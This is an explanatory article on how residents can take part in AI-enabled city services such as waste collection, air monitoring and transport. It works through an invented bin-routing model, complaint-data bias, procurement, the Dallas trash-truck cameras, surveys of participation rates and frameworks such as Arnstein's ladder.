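# Citizen participation in AI-enabled urban projects

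## How city services use AI and where residents can influence it

Citizen participation in AI-enabled urban projects is the involvement of residents in city services and plans that use artificial intelligence to make, rank or inform decisions. Artificial intelligence here means a system that learns from data, or a program that searches automatically for the best route or schedule. Residents are everyone who lives in the area a system affects, whatever their legal citizenship. Any arrangement through which they take part counts as participation, however little influence it gives them.

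Many of these projects carry the label "smart city", a term with no agreed definition. It spread from about 2005, when technology companies began selling information systems to city governments as a way to run services more efficiently. Critics objected that the companies' products shaped the projects more than residents' needs did. In 2025, UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, took up that complaint in its non-binding *Draft international guidelines on people-centred smart cities*, which contrast earlier technology-led models with change "for" and "with" people. According to the guidelines, 51% of public authorities report difficulty engaging local communities, and only 20% of residents actively take part in smart city initiatives.

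### AI in waste, air quality and transport

Waste services use AI largely to recognise objects in pictures. A camera photographs material on a conveyor belt, a program trained on many labelled pictures identifies each item, and a robot arm or air jet can then pick it out. At the Sunset Park sorting plant in New York, the supplier Greyparrot estimates that 89% of the aluminium is recoverable (Wallace, 2026, *Greyparrot, Circular Services, pilot AI technology at New York MRF*). Cameras on collection trucks, such as those in Tacoma, Washington, check for contamination, meaning items that do not belong in the recycling, before the material reaches a plant. Collection companies also use AI for routing, pricing and safety, and one of them, Waste Connections, plans to spend $100 million on AI through 2027 (Wallace and Quinn, 2026, *Waste industry leaders increasingly adopt AI for routing, pricing,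 safety*).

Official air quality monitoring stations are accurate but expensive, so a city has few of them. Cheap sensors can cover many more streets, but heat and humidity distort their readings. To calibrate a sensor, technicians leave it beside an official station for several weeks, fit a formula that adjusts its readings to match the station's, and then move it to the street it will monitor. Forecasting models use past readings, weather and traffic to estimate tomorrow's pollution.

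In transport, a routing program uses stops, travel times and vehicle sizes to search for the most efficient set of routes that serves every stop. Timetable planners use forecasts of passenger numbers to decide how many buses to run. Adaptive traffic signals estimate the queue on each approach and give the longest queue more green time. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) mention traffic, transit and waste among the areas where local governments seek benefits from AI. They criticise other uses, such as automated traffic tickets and gunshot detection, for deepening inequality.

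### One system through the project lifecycle

The project lifecycle is the sequence of stages a system goes through: choosing the problem, buying or building the system, collecting data, training, testing, running, and retiring it. For example, an invented city of 1,000 streets has household bins that sometimes overflow. It has one spare truck, which can visit 120 streets a week, and wants to use a model to choose which streets get the extra collection.

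The head of waste services would normally choose the problem and probably describe it as too few collections. A resident might know that landlords supply too few bins, or that the truck comes the day before the street market. Larger bins or a different collection day might then help more than any model. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) calls this stage *problem formulation*, and it affects every later stage. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) proposes a lifecycle in which citizens are joint decision-makers throughout, and at this stage the team asks how citizens' perspectives will reshape the problem statement. Residents who join later can still improve the model, but by then the city has usually stopped considering alternatives such as larger bins.

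The waste and IT departments next decide whether to buy the model or build it. Residents could press for a public vote before the city commits. Suppose, for now, that city staff build it.

The analysts need training data, the past examples that a model learns from. Each example describes one street in one week, including the number of households, the season, the weather, and whether the bins overflowed. Analysts usually choose from records the city already keeps. This city has never recorded overflows, only complaints about them, so the analysts treat a complaint as an overflow. Residents could challenge that substitution, or supply the missing records by photographing their bins on fixed days.

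### Why complaint records can mislead a model

Suppose the bins on Mill Street and Station Road each overflow 40 times in a year. Mill Street's residents complain about 30 of those overflows and Station Road's about 10. A model trained on the complaints estimates that Mill Street's bins overflow three times as often, and sends the truck there. The data can't reveal the mistake because it doesn't include the overflows that nobody reported.

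Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to measure the difference from duplicate reports. In their model, once a problem exists, reports about it arrive at random at a steady average rate of λ per day, so the average wait for the first report is 1/λ days. The first report establishes that the problem exists. The researchers then count any further reports until the city responds or a fixed period runs out:

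λ = further reports ÷ total days of observation

If 50 overflowing bins in one district attract 20 further reports over a combined 200 days, the reporting rate, λ, is 0.1 per day and the average wait for a report is ten days. If 50 bins in another district attract 60 further reports over the same time, λ is 0.3 per day and the average wait is just over three days.

Liu and his co-authors applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and 900,000 to two Chicago departments. They found that some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others, even after allowing for the type of incident. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher population density, higher incomes and larger shares of graduates and white residents. The formula assumes that neighbours keep reporting at the same rate after the first report as before it. The researchers checked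 their estimates against storms, whose approximate times they knew.

Inspections that do not depend on complaints offer another correction. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspection results, leaving out inspections that complaints had probably prompted. On real data, predictions from both sources correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the inspection results as predictions from reports alone, though this ratio would also be large if the reports-only predictions were very weak. The practical obstacle is that inspection results were available for only five of the 139 types of complaint.

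A fairness rule does not by itself fix gaps in the complaint data. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on a model for handling New York's complaints, judges fairness by how many complaints the city escalates relative to how many it receives. Station Road could look well served on such a measure, since the city might act on a fair share of its 10 complaints while 30 overflows went unseen. Residents of the invented city could ask for an inspector to visit a random sample of streets every week, which requires no knowledge of AI.

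### Training, testing, running and retiring the model

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the past examples as closely as possible. A prediction is an estimate, such as a 70% chance that Station Road's bins will overflow next week. To turn predictions into a truck's round, the system also needs an objective, which is the quantity, or weighted mix of quantities, that its developers set it to maximize or minimize. They might choose to minimize the number of overflowing bins, the number of households living beside one, or the number of complaints. Minimizing complaints would send the truck back to Mill Street even if the data were perfect. Developers usually set the objective, but residents don't need to read code to argue about whom the extra collections should help.

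Developers test the model by comparing its predictions with records from weeks that were not used to train it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 streets overflow in a test week, and the model lists 120 streets, including 70 of those that overflow. The other 50 on the list are false alarms, which send a truck where it isn't needed, and the 30 overflowing streets left off the list are missed cases. The model is right about 920 streets, or 92%, but a model that predicted no overflow anywhere would be right about 900, or 90%.

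Developers and managers normally decide whether such results are good enough. Residents could ask where the 30 missed streets are, because an overall score doesn't show whether they are concentrated in one district. They could also say which kind of error does more harm. A false alarm wastes some fuel on an unnecessary trip, while a missed overflow may attract rats. If the system is used to issue fines, a false alarm could lead to a household being wrongly fined.

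Once the model is running, managers decide how often to retrain it, and crews decide how closely to follow its list. Residents can report its mistakes, provided someone is assigned to act on the reports. Managers also decide when to retire the model and what happens to its records. Residents could ask for a review date and for data about their homes to be deleted.

*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) describes interviews about public-sector AI in which developers were most prominent in formulating, developing and evaluating systems. Interviewees seldom mentioned involving the people whose data the systems used. Evaluation came up 90 times and monitoring 10 times. One interviewee thought a citizens' focus group would be less relevant for road repairs. The New York research gives reason to doubt that, because road repair is one of the services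 for which the city relies on residents' reports, which are uneven.

### What a purchase settles before residents hear of it

Many cities do not build their own models. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to develop AI. For a full competitive purchase, staff publish a description of what they need, score the suppliers' proposals, see demonstrations from the leading suppliers and sign a contract. The cities had to sign before they could use the system, and they often did not renegotiate afterwards. Several employees regretted the terms once harms had appeared.

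In the bin example, the supplier might bring a model already trained on other cities' streets, an objective already chosen, and its own limits on what outsiders may examine. Changing any of these after the contract is signed would require the supplier's agreement, and perhaps more money. Some councils vote on every contract, which gives the public a chance to influence the decision. But staff can often buy cheap tools, or accept free ones, without competitive bidding or review, and a city that adopts another government's contract may skip negotiation. The sample leaned towards large cities and included neither residents nor suppliers, so this account reflects the perspective of people working in city government.

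Dallas, Texas, went through much of this sequence in public. An early pilot of AI cameras on waste trucks found nearly 3,000 violations of city property rules in a few days, and officials decided to go ahead (People Newspapers, *AI Trash Trucks Spill the Dirt on City Code Violations*). A count of detections is a poor test of the system because it includes any false alarms and omits missed cases. In December 2025 the council approved a three-year contract worth about $2.56 million. The city said the contract was meant to improve truck routes and enforce the property rules (City of Dallas, *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology*, 2025). City Detect supplies the cameras and software, and human reviewers can use the results to issue fines (DeGeurin, *Garbage trucks analyze thousands of homes with AI-powered cameras*, 2026).

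Trials of AI cameras on Dallas garbage trucks began in April 2026. *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that by early September the cameras had flagged more than 21,000 properties, each with a "blight score" from 1 to 4, and that residents were asking who had defined blight. The supplier configures the software to the city's requirements, so officials, unlike residents, had a say in the definition. By 18 September the system had led to almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations, according to *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices* (Brown, 2026). A council member proposed cutting the funding but set the proposal aside when the city manager agreed to a hearing in December 2026.

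In a community survey, Dallas residents ranked enforcement of property rules seventh among 22 services that should be a priority, according to an editorial in Government Technology. This supports spending money on enforcement, but it does not show whether the paint on one homeowner's chimney deserved the score of 2 it received.

Cities could write citizen participation into their contracts with AI suppliers. *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls procurement "a moment of democratic authorization" and proposes terms for recruiting and paying participants and for forbidding certain uses, including punitive enforcement without due process. For later stages, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) proposes adding an update schedule, conditions for pausing the system, new approval for any change of scope and a plan for retiring the system. Neither proposal has results to judge it by. Amsterdam requires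 suppliers to show how they will engage citizens, though Saxena and colleagues described its strategy in 2025 as still in testing.

### Forms of participation

Ways of taking part differ in how much residents' input can change decisions about the system, including whether to build it. The best-known scale for ranking them is Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, which runs from manipulation up to citizen control.

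In a consultation, an authority asks residents for their views but is free to ignore them. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), an analysis of official and community documents about public-sector algorithms, quotes a county that described community engagement as a priority and counted six project meetings. The quoted sentence doesn't report what residents said at those meetings, so it isn't evidence that they had any influence.

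In co-design, residents and developers work out the problem, the requirements or the design together. In the bin example, they might agree on the objective before anyone trains a model. In citizen sensing, residents collect measurements or reports that a system then uses, such as photographs of bins or readings from a balcony sensor. This can change what a model learns even if officials alone set the objective. Residents can also oversee a system in use with the help of an algorithm register, a public list in which an authority describes the algorithms it uses.

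Co-design grew out of participatory design, which emerged in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers and trade unions, including the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union, developed ways for workers to influence the computer systems they would have to use. They held that better communication could not resolve the real conflicts of interest within organisations. Residents seldom have an equivalent of the unions that bargained for those workers.

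All these arrangements can serve as participation for AI, in which residents shape an AI system's design, use or oversight. AI for participation, by contrast, means using AI to gather, summarise or illustrate residents' views on some other matter. For example, if a city uses a language model to summarise 2,000 comments on a new square, residents may influence the square without being asked about the model.

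## Working for residents and working with them

A city can serve residents well without involving them. If it uses a forecasting model to send a spare truck to the streets that need it, the city is working for the households there, even if none of them has heard of the model. It works with residents when they take an active part in the project, for example by helping to decide what the truck's round should achieve. A project can benefit residents, involve them, do both or do neither.

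In *Opening up Smart Cities* (2016), Degbelo, Granell and colleagues criticized smart city projects for often treating people as collectors of data for improving city services. They proposed "deep participation", which means working with a community and not just for it or on it. A city that tracked residents' movements through their phones without involving them would be working on them. They wrote that deep participation is about "raising awareness, building capacity, and strengthening communities".

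This definition doesn't mention influence over decisions. Officials could meet it by running workshops that teach residents a lot about air pollution, while making every decision about the sensors themselves. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data for public AI, sets a stricter test, under which residents can question and shape the algorithms that affect their lives. It also distinguishes AI that helps residents with daily tasks from involving residents in design, which is close to the distinction between working for residents and working with them.

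Deep participation was one of six challenges that Degbelo and his co-authors set for smart cities. The other five were:

- data literacy: residents learn to interpret data and the services that use it
- paired data: analysts combine measurements with residents' own observations and opinions
- open standards: the city publishes data in formats that anyone can use
- personal services: a service adapts to each person's needs and abilities
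- persuasive interfaces: an app or screen encourages people to change their behaviour

A city could publish open data, personalise an app and use it to encourage recycling without asking residents anything. Encouraging recycling is close to the opposite of participation, because the city is trying to shape what residents do.

### A count of 29 projects

Six years later, *An Empirical Analysis of AI Contributions to Sustainable Cities (SDG11)* (Gupta and Degbelo, 2022) used the six challenges as criteria to judge real projects. SDG 11 is the United Nations goal of making cities inclusive, safe, resilient and sustainable.

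The researchers took 16 projects from an Oxford database of AI projects that serve the UN goals. Those projects had all run for at least six months with no measured negative impact. For the rest, they searched CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, on 3 October 2021. The search terms included words as broad as "planning", "searching" and "algorithm", and returned 333 results. The researchers kept only the 13 projects that had developed an AI system.

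They then used published descriptions to record what each of the 29 projects did, whom it served and which of the six criteria it met. About half of the projects produced software applications. Others produced prediction models, waste-sorting robots or self-driving vehicles. The largest group, 34%, dealt with disasters such as floods and wildfires.

Gupta and Degbelo found that 76% of the projects served government, 24% companies and 10% citizens. The shares add up to more than 100% because the projects that served citizens also counted as serving government. One of these projects, Qucit, helped people find parking spaces and bikes. The study's list of projects also names citizens as beneficiaries of FiveAI, a self-driving car project, but the 10% figure includes only three projects and FiveAI is not one of them. Including it would raise the share to 14%.

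These shares are a poor guide to who gains from the projects. The researchers identified the beneficiary by who pays for the system, so a flood forecast paid for by a government counts as serving government even if it saves people's homes. They also put research prototypes under government unless the prototype clearly focused on citizens. All 13 projects from the EU database were counted as serving government. Government was a beneficiary of nine of the other 16 (56%).

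The six criteria relate more directly to participation, and only three projects met any of them. Breeze, which provides air quality sensors and data, let residents host a sensor. MEDACTION 4 built a mapping system for public participation that included a neural network, a type of model that learns patterns from examples. The project also held workshops where members of the public discussed the causes and effects of land degradation and desertification. DAYWATER produced Hydropolis, an app about urban storm water that gave guests, ordinary users, managers and administrators different levels of information.

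The Hydropolis app, which Gupta and Degbelo counted as a primitive form of personal service, adjusts information to the reader's role but gives the reader no part in the project. So only Breeze and MEDACTION 4, two of the 29 projects (7%), involved residents. Breeze, in which residents hosted sensors, is a doubtful case because the 2016 definition describes citizens as "more than human sensors collecting data". Hosting a sensor would meet that definition if the hosts learned from the readings or acted on them together.

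### How far to trust the finding

Gupta and Degbelo concluded that many projects were still working for citizens and not with them, but their sample of 29 projects is too small to estimate how many. Three of the projects met at least one criterion. If the 29 had been a random sample of all such projects, the 95% interval for the share meeting at least one criterion would run from about 4% to 26%. Two projects involved residents, and the same calculation for that share gives an interval of about 2% to 22%.

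Those intervals account only for chance, and the sample was not random. Twelve of the 13 projects from the EU database were about the environment, and many projects in that database finished before 2015. CAMELS estimated how much carbon the land absorbs, and ENVISNOW estimated snow depth from satellite data. Residents could probably have contributed little to a snow-depth algorithm, so their absence from ENVISNOW is weak evidence about bus or waste services. But including these older projects doesn't explain the low count, because two of the projects counted, MEDACTION 4 and DAYWATER, came from the EU database. Without that database, only Breeze would remain, out of 16 projects.

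The EU database supplied nearly half the sample, so the sample was heavily European. The study therefore can't show whether cities elsewhere involve residents more or less.

Another weakness is that the count relies on published descriptions. It may be too low if developers left out public meetings that shaped a forecasting tool, or too high if they mentioned workshops that changed nothing. Gupta and Degbelo also considered coding how successful each project was, but gave up because most of the documentation did not make clear how anyone had evaluated the system.

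*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which examined the documents of four participatory urban AI projects, lists five things a project should record: how it recruited people, what roles they and any intermediaries had, what they consented to, what it paid them, and how their input influenced the result. Without a record of that influence, a reader can learn that residents took part but not whether their input made any difference.

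### What newer surveys have counted

Gupta and Degbelo expected citizens' involvement to become more pronounced as the field matured. Later surveys can't confirm this because they measured different things.

The highest recent figure comes from a survey that UN-Habitat launched in February 2023. Ben Dhaou, Isagah and colleagues (2024) analysed about 118 responses in *Global assessment of Responsible AI in cities*. Among cities already using AI, 61% informed the public about its development and deployment, and 32% created AI systems with the public. Among cities still planning AI, 35% informed the public, so many residents may hear of a system only after the city has made the main choices.

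The 32% figure is a share of cities, while Gupta and Degbelo counted projects. If ten cities each run 20 AI systems, and three of those cities have each developed one system with residents, then 30% of the cities work with residents, but on only three of the 200 systems, or 1.5%. The answers also came from city managers, experts and others reached through professional networks, and nobody asked residents whether they agreed.

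Ahmadi's master's thesis *AI and Smart City*, from the 2025-26 academic year, covers 393 AI initiatives from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 161 connected government with citizens, mostly by delivering services to them, and Ahmadi describes citizens in such projects as recipients. Only 67 initiatives, or 17%, improved transparency or participation, while 352 improved administrative efficiency. The number that involved residents could be lower or higher than 67, because a project could qualify through transparency alone, and a bus service designed with passengers might be counted only under better public services.

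*Making AI Work for the Public* (Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia, 2025) is a US study based on interviews with more than 40 officials and experts and a review of 12 city projects that used generative AI. It concluded that governments were mostly using AI to improve what they already did. The review covered projects that aimed for scale and had attracted news coverage, so the 12 do not represent all city projects.

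Larger collections of projects don't establish what share involve residents. The Barcelona research centre CIDOB (2024) analysed an atlas of more than 200 urban AI initiatives in 70 cities, all chosen for their stated commitment to ethical principles. It checked them against six principles, including transparency, privacy and accountability but not participation. Its researchers found that many cities publish little about their AI projects and that officials seldom answered questions. Another atlas, of 131 participatory projects, can't be used to work out the share because it leaves out projects that don't involve residents.

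### The Quebec study

In *The status quo*, Jieutsa studied the use of AI by municipalities in the Canadian province of Quebec. From 77 documents published between 2020 and 2025, Jieutsa identified 172 municipalities, out of 1,123, that used AI. About 32 had more advanced tools, such as programs that find potholes in pictures from municipal vehicles or predict which water mains will break. By this count, most Quebec municipalities have not yet adopted AI, and their residents could still influence whether they do.

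Jieutsa also interviewed 13 people involved in deploying or governing AI, six of them elected officials. They valued the technology for saving time. One said that demand from citizens had risen by nearly 400% and that no employees had been added for five years. Another called AI "the employee you don't need to hire". Municipalities relied heavily on companies and nonprofits to find, choose and install the tools, and several adopted them after attending training.

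Jieutsa concluded that citizen participation "remains marginal in the lifecycle" and recommended citizens' assemblies, consultations and co-design. Jieutsa did not count how many projects involved residents, and none of the interviewees was chosen to speak as a resident. The study is therefore good evidence of what officials wanted from AI but weaker evidence of how often residents took part.

None of these studies gives a reliable figure for the share of projects that involve residents. Although they come from different countries and used different methods, they all fit the view that such projects are a minority. Gupta and Degbelo were probably right about that, but their 10% is not a reliable estimate for today's cities.

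### Local knowledge and what it costs

Even an exact count would not show whether cities should involve residents more often. The argument that they should rests on three claims: residents know things that are missing from the data, design involves value choices, and people affected by a system are entitled to a say in it.

The uneven complaint records in New York and Chicago support the claim about knowledge. A project in Dorchester, a mixed-income neighbourhood of Boston, supports it less directly. According to Kleiman and colleagues, a community group there was tired of the city government's misperceptions of the area, so it built its own AI tool, On the Porch, to represent the neighbourhood. This shows that residents thought the city's picture was wrong, but it doesn't establish that theirs was more accurate.

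The main objection to participation is that a city can often get the same knowledge more cheaply, for example from random inspections or from collection crews, who already know which bins overflow. *The urban right to AI* acknowledges that participation often depends on training, facilitation, translation and sustained pay, and says that cities must budget for them. Participation also takes time. Ben Dhaou and her co-authors describe an AI project to save energy in Copenhagen's buildings, where the companies and public bodies involved needed about six months to agree on a common mission. A Quebec official with no new staff for five years might reasonably prefer to send out an inspector. Meetings may also attract the people who already complain, which would repeat the bias in the records.

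Whether the cost of involving residents is reasonable depends on the size of the project. Suppose a city pays 40 residents $25 an hour to attend three two-hour meetings. Their 240 hours would cost $6,000. If facilitators, interpreters and rooms tripled that to $18,000, the total would be 0.7% of Dallas's $2.56 million camera contract. The same meetings would be excessive for one department's month-long trial of a free chatbot.

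Inspectors are good at counting what the city has asked them to count, but they are less likely than residents to notice that the truck comes the day before the street market, because nobody has told them to look for it. Residents are therefore most useful when the city might have misunderstood the problem, and easier to replace when it only needs more measurements. In both cases, their knowledge is a reason for the city to listen to them, but letting them decide needs a further justification.

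### Choices that data cannot settle

The claim about values is a stronger reason to share decisions. Suppose the invented city is comparing two rounds for its spare truck. The efficient round leaves 100 overflows a week across the city, but the worst-served district has 30 more of them than the best-served. The even round leaves 112 overflows, and the gap between those districts is only 10. The developers could give each round a score and choose the lower one:

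score = total overflows + w × gap between districts

The efficient round scores 100 + 30w and the even round 112 + 10w, so the two are equal when w is 0.6. The program chooses the efficient round if w is smaller than that and the even round if it is larger. Past records can help estimate the overflows and the gaps, but they can't determine w, which is the number of extra overflows the city would accept to narrow the gap by one. Somebody has to choose w, and leaving the gap out of the formula sets it to zero.

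IEAI (2025), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, sees public participation as a way to deliberate on such values and trade-offs. It also lists persistent difficulties, including making sure participants are well informed and connecting their input to policy.

A harder objection is that residents already have elected representatives. Councillors answer to the whole electorate, which can vote them out. They can also weigh overflowing bins against libraries and housing, while participants in a workshop about bins consider only that problem. If 40 volunteers preferred a weight of 1 and the council preferred 0.3, it is hard to see why the volunteers' choice should prevail.

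This is a good argument about who should have the final word, but councils don't always have it. Johnson and colleagues found that cheap or free tools can bypass them, and even when a council votes on a contract, it may never see the algorithm's weights or scoring rules. Jieutsa argues that algorithms in Quebec increasingly shape decisions in advance by setting priorities and defining categories. However, six of the 13 people in that study were elected officials, so staff and suppliers were not always making the decisions alone.

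A city could close much of this gap by putting w to a council vote, without holding any workshops. Involving residents as well could help because councillors may not know how people in different districts would weigh the trade-off, and they won't learn this from an election, which covers hundreds of issues at once. Children and many foreign nationals are also affected by the result but can't vote. The council could keep its authority by having residents work through the two rounds and recommend a weight, which it would then adopt or explain publicly why it had chosen another.

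### A claim to a say

The third claim is that people are entitled to a say in a system that affects their homes, money or movements, even if they know nothing that the city doesn't and the council chooses wisely. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* takes this view, describing real participation as giving residents the option to question and shape algorithms.

Many residents may just want a good service. A bus passenger wants the bus to arrive, and probably doesn't want to discuss how the city schedules it. Data-Smart City Solutions (2026), a Harvard programme on city government, cites evidence that failing to respond effectively to local problems erodes trust. A city that ran excellent workshops but left bins overflowing could well lose trust. But the programme also recommends digital feedback loops with residents, because a city has to know what the problems are before it can respond to them.

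The low participation that UN-Habitat reported doesn't show what people want either, because it could reflect a lack of interest, time or invitations. Researchers have begun to use survey experiments to measure how much people value having a say compared with other features of a system.

An entitlement can also matter to people who rarely use it. Most residents will never appeal a fine, but they would lose something if the city abolished appeals. Residents may not agree on what "good service" means. In Dallas, the cameras may serve residents who want tidier streets, while other residents ask who decided what counts as blight.

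The claim's weakness is that it has no obvious limit. Nearly every city decision affects somebody, and no city could hold a workshop on each one. A workable version would give people more say when they have more at stake. A Dallas homeowner facing a citation would then get more say than a passenger whose bus comes two minutes later, although a right of appeal might serve the homeowner better than a place in a design workshop.

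## Degrees of influence, from being informed to being in control

Giving people more say when they have more at stake requires a way to tell how much say they have. The usual starting point is still Sherry Arnstein's 1969 paper, *Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, and she took her examples from it and from federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. She called participation "a categorical term for citizen power", meaning that it should redistribute power to people whom political and economic institutions had excluded.

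Her eight rungs, from the bottom up, fall into three groups:

| Group | Rung | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | 1. Manipulation | Sit on committees that exist to win their support |
| Nonparticipation | 2. Therapy | Attend sessions that aim to correct their own behaviour |
| Tokenism | 3. Informing | Receive information, usually with no way to reply |
| Tokenism | 4. Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them |
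| Tokenism | 5. Placation | Advise from a seat on a board while officials keep the right to decide |
| Citizen power | 6. Partnership | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| Citizen power | 7. Delegated power | Hold a majority of seats, or a veto, on a particular plan |
| Citizen power | 8. Citizen control | Govern and manage a whole programme or institution |

Arnstein illustrated informing with a case from Providence, Rhode Island, where officials proposed four playgrounds for the white part of a neighbourhood and two for the black part, although the neighbourhood was half black and half white. When black representatives pointed this out, an official gave a long technical answer about land and costs, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Her example of partnership was Philadelphia, where a residents' organisation held five of the 11 seats on a policy committee,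 received more than $20,000 a month for its own organisers and planners, and reviewed every plan before it went to the city council. A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven, Connecticut, was one rung higher on her ladder of participation, with 11 of 21 seats and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant.

Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. No Model City reached citizen control, because city councils kept final approval.

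Arnstein acknowledged that a realistic scale might have 150 rungs, and that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. Another difficulty is that a rung is a good guide to what residents could win against opposition, but not to what they actually changed. In one of her own examples, planners in Denver thought that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein classed this as consultation, even though it changed the programme.

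### A version for smart cities

By the 2010s, many companies and cities were calling their smart city projects "citizen-centric". Cardullo and Kitchin (2018), in *Being a ‘citizen’ in the smart city*, examined that label in Dublin, using fieldwork from 2014 to 2016 that included about 200 interviews. They found that people often deal with a smart city as customers, a role missing from Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. They therefore added a ninth rung, choice, between therapy and informing. For example, a household that picks an electricity tariff to suit its smart meter is choosing among products that somebody else designed.

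Cardullo and Kitchin also recorded the role people played in each project, what they contributed, the political ideas behind it and whether it was top-down or bottom-up, and called the result a scaffold. They put Dublin's adaptive traffic signals, which count vehicles with 800 sensors in the road, on the lowest rung because drivers were only data points. They classed a website of public data as informing and an online tool for commenting on draft plans as consultation. Tog, a community workshop, and Code for Ireland, a group of volunteers who choose and build their own civic apps, were at the top.

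Examples of partnership or delegated power were hard to find. The closest were hackathons, short events at which programmers build apps, but the sponsors set the aims. This was partly because community groups had seldom tried to start smart city projects, preferring political solutions to technical ones. The scarcity of examples near the top of the scaffold may therefore partly reflect what residents wanted to spend their time on.

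The scaffold shows better than the ladder that one person can be a customer, a data source and an adviser in the same city, but some of its placements are unconvincing. Arnstein's manipulation involves officials who disguise persuasion as participation, and counting cars at a traffic signal involves no such deception. At the other end, the volunteers of Code for Ireland control their own apps, which is much less than controlling a service that the whole city depends on, so a high rung means little unless it is clear what the residents control.

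### Who takes part, how, and with what authority

Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, praised the ladder as a corrective to naive enthusiasm but considered it "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool. He replaced its single scale with three, which cover who takes part, how they communicate and make decisions, and what authority their conclusions have. The authority scale runs from none, where people attend only for their own education, through influence on public opinion and formal advice, to shared government and direct control. Fung combined the three scales into a "democracy cube", in which any arrangement can be placed.

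The ladder doesn't take into account who participates. Most public meetings are open to anyone, and the people who come tend to be wealthier, better educated and more opinionated than their neighbours. Drawing participants by lot is the best way to ensure that they resemble the population. Suppose the invented city lets 12 volunteers set w, the weight its truck program gives to the gap between districts, and ten of them live on Mill Street. The volunteers would have delegated power, several rungs above the influence of 40 residents, drawn by lot, who recommend a weight to the council. But people on Station Road would probably be better off with the 40 residents' recommendation.

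Fung also criticized Arnstein for combining a measure of influence with approval of it, as though more influence were always better. He thought the right amount of authority depends on what has gone wrong. If officials have misread public opinion, a well-informed group with no formal power can correct them. If the system is serving a privileged few, officials usually ignore advice, so residents need authority over the decision.

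Fung gave the example of Porto Alegre in Brazil, where after 1989 assemblies of residents took over decisions about the city's capital spending. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%. Fung credited the assemblies with the improvement in services, although a comparison of before and after can't rule out other causes. People on lower incomes were more likely to take part than the better-off, which suggests that poorer residents will come to meetings that decide something they urgently need.

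Arnstein was less naive about control than this criticism implies. She listed the arguments against it, including higher costs, fragmented services and opportunistic local leaders, and wrote that they were "not to be taken lightly". She answered that residents demanded control after everything else had failed. This argument is strong in a neighbourhood the city has neglected for decades but weak for a bus timetable. Fung is right that a higher rung isn't always better, but the lower rungs carry a particular risk because residents have to give their time before they know whether anyone will listen.

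Neither the ladder nor Fung's cube covers what is being decided. A group drawn by lot could deliberate carefully and have the final say, which would give it a favourable position in the cube, even if it decided only the colour of an app.

### What participants could change in AI projects

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) mainly asked why a project wants participants, who they are, what form their participation takes and "what is on the table". For each question they distinguished four modes: consulting participants, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the process. In the invented city, residents who were consulted might rank three possible rounds for the spare truck. Residents who were included could debate the three, and those who collaborated could draw up rounds of their own. If residents owned the process, they would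 also run it and choose the round.

The researchers used these categories to code 80 papers that reported participatory AI design. In all 80, participants could shape the user interface, such as how the system explained its results. Eight projects let participants shape the system's purpose, and eight let them comment on the model itself, such as its objective or the score at which it would act. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

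None of the 80 projects allowed participants to rule out AI. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the sample, since a team that residents had persuaded not to use AI would be unlikely to publish a paper on AI design. Outside the research literature, people have opposed whole systems, as a council representing benefit recipients did with Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications. The sample also included health, education and online services, so its proportions may not hold for city projects.

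Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors help explain the pattern. Funding ran out, managers had their own targets, and academics needed publications quickly. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagreed, arguing that limited participation can do harm if it exploits people or replaces something more meaningful.

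Some teams used substitutes for the people affected, such as colleagues from a similar background or a model that predicted participants' preferences. A researcher who tried such a model found that participants' priorities changed as they answered questions. A city relying on such a model could therefore follow preferences that residents no longer held.

Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2025), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, found a similar reluctance to share power in a much wider literature. They began with over 3,000 articles from fields including smart cities, public policy and computer science, and sorted the writers' ideas of participation into five themes. Only one theme treated participation as meaningful. The other four presented it as a natural by-product of automating government, something that AI tools make easier, quantification, or a "technocracy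 of trust". With few exceptions, the writers seemed not to challenge experts' authority, and they focused on the process of participation rather than the influence it gave people.

Drawing on Delgado's review of 80 projects, *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes a stronger form of participation, in which marginalised communities can investigate, contest, influence or even dismantle an AI system. Participants in the reviewed projects had nothing close to the power to dismantle one.

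### Participation-washing

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns AI developers against "participation-washing", or presenting a project as participatory when the people involved can change little or nothing. It notes that when cities require workshops for planning approval, the workshops can become performances whose recommendations the experts ignore.

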